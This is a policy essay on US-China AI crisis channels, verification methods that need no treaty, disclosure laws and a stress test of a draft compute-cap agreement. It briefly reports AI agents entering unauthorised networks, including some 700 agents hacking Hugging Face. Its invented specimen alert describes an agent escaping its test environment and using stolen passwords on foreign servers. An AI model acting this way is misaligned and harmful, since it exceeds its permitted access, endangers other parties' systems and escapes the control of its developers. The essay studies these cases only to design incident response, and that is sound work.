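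Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements did not specify which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The outcomes announced in Shenzhen settled none of these questions.

The governments have compatible reasons to fill them. Beijing worries that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

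### Which incidents count

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, because an alert system can't settle accusations.

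Two incidents from 2026 show how hard the definition is to apply. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes. In July, according to Lim and Kok, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian case probably falls below the IAPS threshold, and lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face case meets it.

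But if the June target had been a Chinese health agency, Beijing would have wanted an explanation within hours, because the intrusion would have looked like American espionage. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that a government with little time and information could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A threshold based only on damage would miss such cases. The agreement should require an alert if an incident threatens serious harm in the other country or could reasonably look like an attack to its government.

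The text also needs examples, since officials on duty at night won't have time to interpret a definition. These might include an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control and reached foreign networks, the theft of a powerful model by a criminal group, and an AI failure that disrupts ports, power or payments across a border. Xiao would add newly discovered vulnerabilities, which is riskier because the receiving government could exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it.

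A government can only report incidents it knows about, and companies own most advanced AI systems. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has mature arrangements for companies to report incidents at home, but would start the channel anyway because building them may take too long. That is reasonable as long as each government at least has a phone number that its main AI developers must call to report incidents.

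Governments could also use the channel to announce planned events. For example, a government that plans to let AI agents scan public networks in a large cyber defence exercise could announce the dates and network addresses two weeks ahead. These notices would be more like those under the missile agreements than accident reports are, because the sender knows the facts and the receiver can check them.

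### Who answers the message

In both the US and China, the people who understand advanced models and the people who can make decisions about them work in different offices. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other American agency, but it can't order a company to do anything. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. According to Asia Society, several Chinese agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

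Elmgren and Koh propose pairing a diplomatic office with a technical one in each country. The State Department would lead for the United States with CAISI's support, and the foreign ministry would lead for China with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. Their model is the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a director from the State Department and a deputy who is usually an Air Force officer.

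The pairing is sensible, but an agreement that names only particular agencies could leave one side without a contact if its agency is reorganised. The State Department post that helped lead the Geneva talks no longer exists. It would be safer to require each party to keep a duty desk staffed at all times, with someone who can read a technical report and someone who can reach a minister at any hour, and to tell the other party before its contact details change. Xiao's proposal to begin by naming emergency contact points would let this part start within weeks.

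The channel's connection to trade is another danger. Bessent leads the American side because the AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. According to AsiaOne, the two governments were due to settle the future of their tariff truce in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen. If the same officials handle tariffs and AI alerts, a failed trade meeting could leave no one to run the alert system. The channel should have its own staff and a separate legal instrument.

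### Civilian or military

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts, and China's record supports this. But civilian contacts can be disrupted too, as when China halted nuclear talks between diplomats in 2024.

A purely civilian channel would also be slow when the incident involves a weapon. If an AI-controlled drone strayed towards a Chinese warship, the warning would have to pass from an American commander to the State Department, then to China's foreign ministry and finally to the ship. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, recommends adapting existing defence channels for military AI incidents in the physical world. The best arrangement is probably a civilian desk for most alerts and a military line for incidents involving weapons, with each sending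 the other copies of its alerts. If one closed, the other would still have working contacts.

### Tests, meetings and secrecy

An emergency line needs routine messages to keep working. Without them, passwords expire, trained staff move to other jobs, and neither side knows whether the other is listening. The Moscow-Washington hotline, set up in 1963, carries a test message every hour.

Frequent tests also reveal a closure sooner. If one desk stopped listening at a random moment, the other would find out after an average of three and a half days with weekly tests, or about four hours with tests every eight hours. North Korea cut the inter-Korean lines despite the regular calls, but Seoul found out the same day through those calls.

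Officials also need meetings to agree on definitions, review past alerts and practise with invented incidents. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue for this work, modelled on the maritime talks. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, and they did not resume for 20 months. Officials can postpone this work that long, but they can't delay urgent alerts, so no alert should depend on a meeting having taken place.

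The agreement should fix the meeting dates, for instance the first Tuesday of March and September, so that governments don't have to agree on a new date at each meeting. The September statements provided for only one further exchange, in November. India and Pakistan never have to negotiate the date of their exchange, so neither can demand concessions for agreeing to one. If a government refuses to attend an AI meeting, it should still have to send its written report on the scheduled date.

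Secrecy matters because a government that sends an alert is admitting to an incident. Xiao notes that Bessent has floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, so a Chinese official might fear that reporting an escaped Chinese model would give Washington the evidence to justify them. The receiving government should promise to use an alert only to respond to the incident, and not to publish it or cite it as grounds for sanctions. Nobody can fully enforce that promise, so the alert should contain as little sensitive information as possible.

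### A rule that the channel stays open

The central rule could read: "Neither party may close or suspend this channel for any reason. If one party stops answering, the other will continue to send messages." No court would enforce this rule, but a government that closed the channel would find it harder to pass that off as an ordinary diplomatic protest, because it would be breaking an explicit promise.

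IAPS recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments and with provisions for renewal. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but renewal would be a mistake if it required a fresh decision by both governments, because each could regularly demand something in return. An AI channel should have no end date, like the 1988 launch agreement.

The agreement should be strictest about the duty to answer messages, for example by requiring each desk to acknowledge every message within 30 minutes. This duty is easier to check than a duty to send alerts, because often only the sender knows that an incident has occurred.

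### A specimen alert

The following alert describes an invented accident in which an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and reaches computers at a Chinese port.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | US-2027-004. Real incident, not a drill |
| Urgency | Urgent |
| Time sent | 14 March 2027, 06:40 UTC |
| Time discovered | 14 March, 04:15 UTC. It probably began about six hours earlier |
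| What happened | An AI agent left its test environment and is using stolen passwords to enter outside servers |
| Origin | A private company in the United States. The US government did not order or approve this |
| Effects in China | At least two servers at a port operator in Ningbo. Effects on cargo systems unknown |
| Still active | Yes |
| Confidence | High about the origin, low about the number of servers |
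| How to recognise it | A list of network addresses and file fingerprints, attached |
| Action so far | The company shut down the agent's main servers at 05:30 UTC |
| Requests | Block the listed addresses, keep all logs, and report any effect on cargo systems |
| Next update | By 10:40 UTC, even if nothing has changed |
| Reply needed | Acknowledgement by 07:10 UTC |
| Permitted use | Incident response only |

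The sender may write "unknown" in any field, because waiting for complete information would delay the warning. Since the sender has promised an update, four hours of silence won't look like a cover-up. The form leaves out the model's name, its abilities and the flaw that let it escape, because the port's engineers can respond without them. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a common list of incident types on existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database.

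After an alert, China's desk would acknowledge it, pass the technical details to the port and report what the port found. Both governments would avoid blaming each other in public for the first 24 hours. The United States would keep sending updates until both desks agreed to close the case. The two sides would then review the case at their next scheduled meeting.

The US and Chinese governments should write the form together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours reciprocal exchanges on AI incidents but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

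### How a channel fails

These channels probably fail most often because the government responsible for an incident stays silent. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had military hotlines and an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests, but India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it. Officials who have just made a dangerous mistake need time to find out what happened and may hope that nobody will trace it to them.

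Failing to report an incident also becomes more dangerous as the channel gains a reputation for working. If the United States normally reports its accidents, China may conclude that an unreported intrusion was deliberate, when an American company had caused it accidentally and failed to tell its own government. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as alerts. A government that detects something strange could send the network addresses involved and ask whether the other side recognises them. Governments will sometimes prefer not to ask, because asking reveals what they have detected.

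A low threshold for alerts creates too many of them. Suppose it produces 60 alerts a year, of which three prove serious. Receiving staff who dismissed every alert would be right 95% of the time, and they would soon get into the habit. A stricter threshold might reduce the total to six but miss one of the three serious incidents. It would help to have two levels of urgency, so that the desks could still send all 60 alerts but mark the six that meet the stricter threshold as urgent and the rest as routine.

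An outsider could also forge an alert to start a crisis, and AI has made fake voices and video easy to produce. The desks should sign their messages with cryptographic keys that officials have exchanged in person. A signature proves who sent a message, but the message could still be false. For example, a government could carry out a cyberattack and describe it as an escaped AI agent. That alert would at least confirm where the attack came from, and the victim should keep its logs to check the rest of the account.

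Either side may try to use the channel to gather intelligence. An alert can reveal which company had the accident and how quickly the government noticed. A government could also report a fake incident to see which networks its rival rushed to protect. Using a short form, with no follow-up questions about the model, limits what each side can learn. In November, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could still hinder the exchange.

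Finally, a government may close the channel as punishment. Elmgren and Koh also fear that China could demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They think the best protection is for both governments to see similar risks, so that neither believes it is doing the other a favour. But a country that pulled far ahead in AI would have more accidents to report and fewer to hear about, and might come to see the channel as a burden.

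When one side stops answering a channel, the other should usually keep sending messages. In July 2025 South Korea wanted to return six North Koreans who had drifted into its waters. The North was not answering its hotlines, so South Korea passed the details through a separate line belonging to the UN Command, which oversees the Korean armistice. Nobody replied, but North Korean boats were waiting at the handover point. An AI agreement should name a similar backup route, such as the two embassies or a third country, and a party that gets no reply should assume its messages are still being read.

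### Talking without signing

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before the Beijing summit, supports talks with China but opposes formal agreements. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, fears that talks will gradually lead to limits that only one side respects. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan renounced in 1934 after the other members had planned their fleets around its limits, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. It considers AI even less suited to a treaty, because inspectors can measure a battleship's tonnage but have nothing comparable to measure in an AI model.

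Both of R Street's examples are treaties that restricted weapons. A state that honours an alert agreement gives up no research, chips or models, so a partner that cheats gains little beyond the information in the alerts. R Street itself recommends crisis management channels and praises the Moscow-Washington hotline, which the two governments established by a memorandum signed in 1963.

The institute's warning about drift is still useful. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want the two sides to use the AI dialogue to exchange technical practices instead of bargaining over limits, and would keep export controls and open-source models off the agenda. An alert agreement could state that it does not limit AI development, and that neither side may make its alerts conditional on any other negotiation.

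Refusing to sign anything would leave the details to whichever officials are in office. Both presidents supported the Geneva talks, but no signed text required anyone to continue them, and they ended after one meeting. The maritime talks also stopped, despite a signed agreement, but when relations improved, the officers could resume under that agreement. The AI officials had to start again, and by late November they had still not said publicly who would answer an alert.

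## Showing restraint without a partner

An incident channel needs someone on the other side to read the messages. Even when no agreement is working, though, a government can promise restraint on its own and try to prove that it is keeping the promise. The best-known examples are the nuclear pledges that Washington and Moscow made at the end of the Cold War.

### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and in January 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin each promised more.

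Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, explains that Bush worried about who would control the Soviet Union's warheads as it broke up, and that he was ready to take most of the pledged American steps whatever Moscow did. Largely because of the pledges, the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

The pledges included no verification. Even so, Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), are certain that the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships, because anyone can follow its military planning and procurement closely enough to tell. They think Russia probably did too, but are much less confident because its planning is secret.

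Vague wording made Russian compliance even harder to judge. Gorbachev promised to move many warheads to "central storage", which American observers took to mean sites far from operational bases. According to Koch, the phrase seems to have meant only that a particular defence ministry directorate would be in charge of the warheads. The two governments also agreed to exchange progress reports, but the Russian ones became less and less informative until the exchange stopped.

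In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said it had cut the country's tactical nuclear weapons by 75% and put the rest in central storage. In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia was still keeping ground-force nuclear warheads it had promised to eliminate. In 2022 it found Russia in compliance with the pledges, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Nothing in the pledges lets outsiders check which finding was right.

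A government's demonstration can also fail to convince anyone. In January 2019, when the United States was accusing Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile, Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a canister for it. The United States did not attend, and objected that the display could not change the fact that the missile had flown further than the treaty allowed.

### A public draw for empty silos

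In a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig propose a more convincing method called *demonstrative verification*. A state proves its restraint through a published procedure that outsiders can check, with no treaty partner taking part. In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos pledges to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them.

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
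2. It writes a secret, numbered list of 200 empty silos and adds a long random number to each name. The state then publishes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each entry, which commits it to the list without revealing it. Without the random numbers, anyone could hash all 300 silo names and look for matches.
3. Every six months, at a time fixed well in advance, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. Patton and Podvig suggest a University of Chile service that draws partly on earthquake readings, though the EuroMillions lottery would also work.
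4. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that these are the entries it sealed. The same random source then picks one of the two silos.
5. The next day the state opens that silo while commercial satellites photograph it.

Commercial satellite images may not show whether an open silo holds a missile. Patton and Podvig suggest leaving the lid open for a long time, since a state is very unlikely to expose a working missile and its warheads to the weather. A crew could also livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo for satellites to photograph over the following week. The pattern would show that the crew had been there, but a government could still fake the video of the inside, so leaving the lid open is better evidence.

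China could use this method without accepting a treaty limit. Independent experts estimated in 2025 that it had recently built about 350 silos and loaded only about 30 of them. China could show that most were empty without identifying more than a few of them.

### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose the state secretly deploys 150 missiles. Only 150 of its silos are then empty, so 50 of the 200 entries on its sealed list must be false. If those entries are loaded silos, each draw has a 25% chance of picking one. If one is picked, the state must either open a loaded silo or call off the demonstration, and either would expose it. The table extends this calculation to other numbers of missiles.

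| Missiles deployed (limit 100) | Loaded silos on the "empty" list | Chance of exposure per draw | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 125 | 25 | 12.5% | 41% | 66% |
| 150 | 50 | 25% | 68% | 90% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |

The procedure is therefore good at exposing large violations within a few years, but not small ones. The state could try to unload its 50 extra missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, but that would take 100 operations every six months, which Patton and Podvig think others would probably notice.

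A cleverer cheat would leave loaded silos off the list. It could list the 150 silos that really are empty and enter 50 of them twice, so that every silo it opened would be empty. Patton and Podvig draw two entries at a time to guard against duplicates, but they acknowledge the chance of finding one is small. In this example it is one in 400 per draw, or about 2% after four years.

A *zero-knowledge proof* could solve this problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that such a proof can show that hidden data obey a rule without revealing the data. The state could use one to prove that its 200 sealed names are all different. The percentages in the table hold only if the state does this or something equivalent.

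The state could also open both silos at each draw, since it already has to reveal both names. With 150 missiles deployed, this would raise the chance of exposure to 44% per draw, and the cumulative chance would reach 90% after two years instead of four. It would give away no extra locations. Patton and Podvig count 20 empty silos disclosed over a decade, but revealing two names per draw already discloses up to 40.

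The day between the draw and the opening also looks too long. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more, and conclude that one day's notice is safe. But Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours. If unloading takes about as long, a prepared crew might empty the chosen silo overnight. The draw should happen only a few hours before the opening, with satellites watching both silos in between.

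Patton and Podvig outline a field test, ideally at one of the 50 American silos that stand empty, but they report no results.

### Letting the rival choose

Morić and Korda want the rival to play a larger part. Their *cooperative technical means* are steps a state takes to help another state's satellites monitor it. The two sides would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data, but without on-site inspections. Instead, one country would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open the lid as a satellite passed over. Crews could also uncover the warheads on a chosen missile for counting, and paint codes on bombers so satellites could identify each aircraft.

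The main advantage over a lottery is that a government can ask to see a particular silo it suspects, whereas a random draw may not reach that silo for years. This works because both sides would already have declared which silos held missiles, a disclosure that the sealed list avoids. The inspecting government could also use its own spy satellites. One satellite photograph that Donald Trump posted online in 2019 showed details of 10 centimetres or smaller, about three times sharper than most high-resolution commercial images.

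Satellites can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Morić and Korda still expect their system to approach New START's level of confidence over time. That seems optimistic, because it depends on the same data exchanges that Russia and the United States stopped in 2023 and have not resumed. Cooperative technical means would suit two governments that have ended inspections but still talk. Demonstrative verification requires less and could start even if the two governments were not talking.

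### What a state could show about its data centres

Demonstrative verification works best for AI when the promise is to leave something unused. A state could publish the coordinates of a planned data centre and leave the ground bare. It could also build the centre but keep it switched off, with the transformers left outside where satellites could see them. A building drawing no power would also look cold in infrared images.

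Patton and Podvig's second design suits idle equipment better than the silo draw. To show that nuclear weapons are staying in storage, a state would place concrete blocks or metal containers in front of the bunker doors. Radar satellites might detect if anyone moved them even slightly, though this still needs testing. A government could store surplus AI chips in a building with similar barriers.

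| Promise | What the state could show | What outsiders still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build a data centre | An empty site | Whether the chips went elsewhere |
| To keep a finished data centre switched off | A cold building with its transformers removed | How quickly it could start |
| To keep chips in storage | Undisturbed barriers at the doors | Whether the building holds all the declared chips |
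| To train nothing above the compute cap | Nothing useful from outside | What the running chips are doing |

The silo method depends on three conditions that AI mostly lacks. One is that the sites are hard to hide. The public list of 300 silos is probably complete for this reason, but chips can run in an ordinary building, so a state that switches off one data centre may still be running another that it has not listed.

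Missiles also take hours to load and are of little use unless they stay loaded. At the computing rate used earlier, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A state that showed its idle data centres every six months could finish a forbidden run between viewings, so the evidence that they are idle has to be continuous. Barriers and missing transformers provide such evidence.

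A government acting alone can show that it is holding back from building or using computing capacity, but it can't yet show outside observers that a running data centre is keeping to a training cap. This matters because most data centres will be running. An observer can see from above whether an open silo contains a missile, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same as one answering customers' questions. The state could publish signed records from its chips, but a rival would have to trust hardware that it could no longer inspect.

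### Sealing records until relations recover

A state that can't prove today what its data centres are doing can still preserve evidence for later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed a way to do this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. American negotiators wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but the North Koreans had reason to fear that the list would be used to target those sites if talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

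The design divides a map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points. Each point gets a sealed entry, even if nothing is there, so the number of entries reveals nothing. A computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until a single code remains. North Korea would publish only that code, which would fit on a slip of paper. Later it could open one entry and supply the few hashes that connect it to the published code, without revealing anything about other sites.

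The entries for empty places matter most. If American intelligence later suspected a site that North Korea had not revealed, the United States could send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry read "nothing here", an inspector would have to go and look. North Korea could not claim that it had forgotten to mention the site, because it had already committed to an answer for every point on the map.

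*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists cryptographic escrow as a concept relevant to AI. A country could apply it by creating a daily entry for each large data centre, recording what it ran or that it was idle. A country with 100 of these centres would make 36,500 entries a year, and opening one entry would require only 16 other hashes. The country could publish one code a month without anyone's agreement. It would also need entries for places without a data centre, so that if a hidden one were discovered, the country would already have committed itself to an answer.

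Each entry should include a recent number from an outside source, as Philippe and colleagues recommend, to prove that the state did not prepare the entry long before. The publication date proves that the entry was written no later than that. Together, the number and the publication date establish when the record was made to within about a month, which would stop a government from inventing an innocent history once inspectors were due to return.

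A seal shows that nobody has altered a record, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors would have to compare it with old satellite images, electricity bills and staff accounts, or repeat parts of a training run. The state might also destroy the originals, leaving inspectors with codes they can't check against anything. A government might accept the suspicion this would raise if the originals would prove that it hadn't shown restraint.

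The hashes have to stay secure for as long as the dispute lasts. If someone found a way to make two records with the same hash, a government could seal one and later produce the other. People have found ways to make such pairs with older hash formulas, although experts expected one of these, SHA-1, to fail years before it did. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several formulas, so that the seal holds as long as one of them remains secure, and renewing the seals if doubts arise. Theft of the original records is probably a more immediate danger, since a thief would get all of them.

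Nuclear researchers have a related idea called *deferred verification*. A state divides its nuclear programme into an open part, where inspectors work, and a closed part, where they inspect almost nothing. It declares very accurately how much uranium and plutonium the closed part contains, and inspectors check the declaration when the material eventually comes out. The state therefore doesn't have to show them any weapons.

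Governments could treat a military data centre the same way, by declaring how many chips it contained and letting inspectors count any that were removed. But counting the chips would not reveal what they had made. Unlike a closed store of plutonium, whose contents stay the same for years, a closed data centre can produce a new model every few months and send it out over a cable.

Sealed training records have the same weakness. Inspectors might prove in 2032 that a state broke the compute cap in 2029, but the forbidden model would already exist. The seals are still worth having because they cost little and would give inspectors a better starting point. They might also restrain officials who expect relations to recover within a few years, but would do little to restrain a government that expects one training run to decide the contest.

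### Publication duties in domestic law

A government can end a voluntary demonstration whenever it loses interest. A law is harder to drop, and it doesn't lapse when a treaty does. Several governments already require AI developers to disclose information, although they do so to protect their own public rather than to reassure rivals.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023.

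| Law | What becomes public | What goes to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers' safety frameworks | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model | Notice of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP; serious incidents involving the most powerful models |
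| China's interim measures on generative AI | Official lists of registered services | Security assessments and algorithm filings for services that could sway public opinion |

These laws would do little to show that a country was keeping to a compute cap. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and the EU's threshold is ten times that cap. A developer could therefore use several times the permitted compute without having to report the training run under either law. The EU Act also excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and China's measures do not apply to models not offered to the Chinese public. A secret government project would probably fall under one of these exceptions.

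The incident reports are more useful, because a government needs them before it can warn a rival. But deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days are too long for an alert that should reach another country within hours. For its incident channel to work, a government would need a much shorter deadline for accidents that might cross a border.

An AI agreement could require each party to write the fallback clause's publication duties into domestic law before the agreement takes effect. The United States, for example, would pass a law requiring the government to publish the country's chip total and its largest training run every March and September. In 2023 US officials chose to publish the country's warhead totals, and a law requiring this would have made publication harder to stop. Patton and Podvig think resuming such publication would be fairly strong evidence that a state meant to keep to New START's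 limits.

The protection would differ between countries. An American president can't repeal an act of Congress, though an administration could enforce it weakly. China's leaders could change or ignore a rule with much less resistance. A Chinese publication law would still have some value, because if it disappeared, other governments would know that something had changed.

### Do these duties bind only the law-abiding?

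The strongest critics of AI arms control think this difference is decisive. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the National Institute for Public Policy's journal, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They add that a country that cheats on a treaty learns about its rival's weapons while revealing little about its own.

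Dodge and Hochberg write about treaties and international regulation, but their argument applies at least as well to duties that a country imposes on itself. An American company that published a false safety report could face a fine, and journalists and former employees would look for mistakes. A Chinese company that misled foreigners with its government's approval would face neither risk. The pledges of 1991 and 1992 also offer some support, because outsiders could confirm what the United States had done on its surface ships but are still unsure what Russia did.

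Dodge and Hochberg's alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making equipment and cloud access. They write that governments cannot inspect or cap computing time, but export controls also require verification, because they work only if someone knows where the chips are and who is using them. They acknowledge that present enforcement has gaps, citing smuggling cases and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. The records needed to enforce export controls would also help to check compliance with an agreement.

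The harm from unequal compliance depends on what the complying side gives up. A rival could learn little from a published safety framework that it could use in a war. Incident reports help the government that receives them even if no other country has a similar law. Sealed records reveal nothing until their owner opens them. But a country that kept to a training cap alone could lose a race to a rival that trained freely.

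Bush's approach in 1991 suggests that governments can judge a unilateral step by asking whether they would still want to take it if their rival did nothing. He invited Moscow to match the American cuts, but made most of them unconditional because they suited the United States anyway. Only his proposals for talks and a further treaty depended on the Soviet answer. The officials Koch interviewed called the pledges a success despite incomplete Russian compliance, although some had an interest in saying so. Koch doubts that governments will repeat the approach, and in 2010 the US Senate said it wanted any further cuts in tactical weapons to be negotiated and verifiable.

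Publishing chip totals is a harder case to judge. The totals would help a rival see how far ahead or behind it was, but Epoch AI has already traced most of the world's frontier chips to their owners, so Beijing would probably learn little from an American total. China's total would be more informative to Washington. The United States could publish first and state in the law that the duty to publish ends after two years unless China publishes comparable figures.

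## Testing a draft agreement against five kinds of rupture

Drafters can find many faults in an agreement before anyone signs it by imagining a particular break in relations and working out which provisions would still operate. The example below does this for two invented AI powers, Blue and Green. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts used similar names, Blue-Land and Green-Land, in a scenario where a weapon killed a foreign pilot (DefenseScoop, 2024).

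### The specimen agreement

Most of the provisions come from the treaty text by Scher and colleagues. There were few alternatives. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), noted that concrete proposals were rare.

| Provision | Specimen agreement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP; inspectors from both states must approve any run above 10²² | Scher and colleagues |
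| Declared data centres | Every cluster stronger than 16 H100 chips, listed within 120 days | Scher and colleagues |
| Data exchange | A new register every 90 days; 14 days' notice before chips move | Scher and colleagues |
| Inspections | Inspectors at declared sites; up to 20 "challenge" inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, if both states agree | Scher and colleagues |
| Disputes | The accused state replies within 36 hours and explains within five days | Scher and colleagues |
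| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Scher and colleagues |
| Duration | Five years, plus two if both states agree | Finke |
| Withdrawal | Four months' notice | Finke |
| Incident channel | A desk in each capital, run by the officials who prepare council meetings | Invented |
| Chips | Blue has 1,000,000 at 60 sites; Green has 500,000 at 40 | Invented |

The specimen keeps the draft's Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and the technical body under it. The draft's articles contain no incident channel, although its appendices recommend hotlines and secure channels as early steps.

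The specimen differs from the draft on withdrawal. The draft has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they readily found in older treaties. A major power would be unlikely to comply, and a government that expected this demand would have good reason to leave without notice.

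In this invented example, Blue knows Green's chip total to within 25,000 while the agreement works. After a complete break, Green could add up to 10,000 chips a month without Blue seeing them.

### Five breaks in relations

The lapse happens at the end of the fifth year and the other four breaks in the middle of the third.

- **Lapse:** Green refuses to extend the agreement, and it expires.
- **Suspension:** Green suspends the whole agreement in protest at Blue's export controls, expels the inspectors and promises to keep to the cap.
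- **Withdrawal:** Green gives four months' notice.
- **Alleged violation:** Blue's satellites photograph a row of cooling towers beside a small building that is not on Green's register. Green says it is a cold store for food.
- **Spillover:** Two warships collide. Green stops attending the council and issuing visas, but takes no legal step against the agreement.

The results below are judgements, guided by what happened to the nuclear agreements. In every case Blue also keeps its satellites and intelligence services.

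| Rupture | Day 1 | Month 6 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | No duties; a register up to 90 days old | Developers have finished models above the old cap | The register is mostly history |
| Suspension | Green's promise on the cap; the last register | The promise, unchecked; Blue has stopped sending data too | The promise, if it lasts, but the cap now permits what once took nine times as much compute |
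| Withdrawal | Everything | No duties for the past two months; a register two to five months old | The register is mostly history |
| Alleged violation | Everything except an inspection of the building | Inspections of other sites; none at all if Blue has attacked the building | An agreement that neither side trusts, or none |
| Spillover | The cap, the register and the inspectors already in place; the channel goes quiet | Inspectors leave as their visas expire; the technical body runs short of money | The cap and perhaps the register |

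The lapse does the widest damage because every duty expires on the same date. Even the incident channel closes, although neither government had complained about it.

Spillover works more slowly, but it shows how much depends on the council and the technical body. The council adopts the technical body's budget and appoints its head for four years. If Green stays away from the council, there is no new budget, and the head's post falls vacant after 18 months. The technical body must approve every planned movement of chips, so without it Blue could not lawfully move a rack between two of its own buildings, except in an emergency.

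Suspension could lead to shutdown orders for both Green and Blue. Under the draft, the owner must switch off any group of chips whose activity the technical body can't verify, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep confirming that the chips stay off. Green would ignore such an order. But it would probably also recall its inspectors from Blue, and to comply with the agreement, Blue would then have to switch off any chips that could no longer be verified. Blue could veto the decision, since each council member can overrule the technical body, but it would be blocking a safety rule it had helped to write.

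The disputed building is the most dangerous case. Green has five days to explain it. Since 10,000 chips could finish a run at the cap in about three days, the forbidden model might exist before the explanation is due. Blue can ask for a challenge inspection, but the council has to approve it by consensus, which gives Green a veto over the inspection of its own building. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

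If Green uses its veto, Blue still has the enforcement article, which lets a state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project sabotage or destroy the equipment as a last resort. The other parties agree not to regard this as a provocation. Scher and colleagues hope short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. But with two states on the council, a ruling against Green needs Green's vote. Blue would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking what may be a cold store, while every article was still formally in force.

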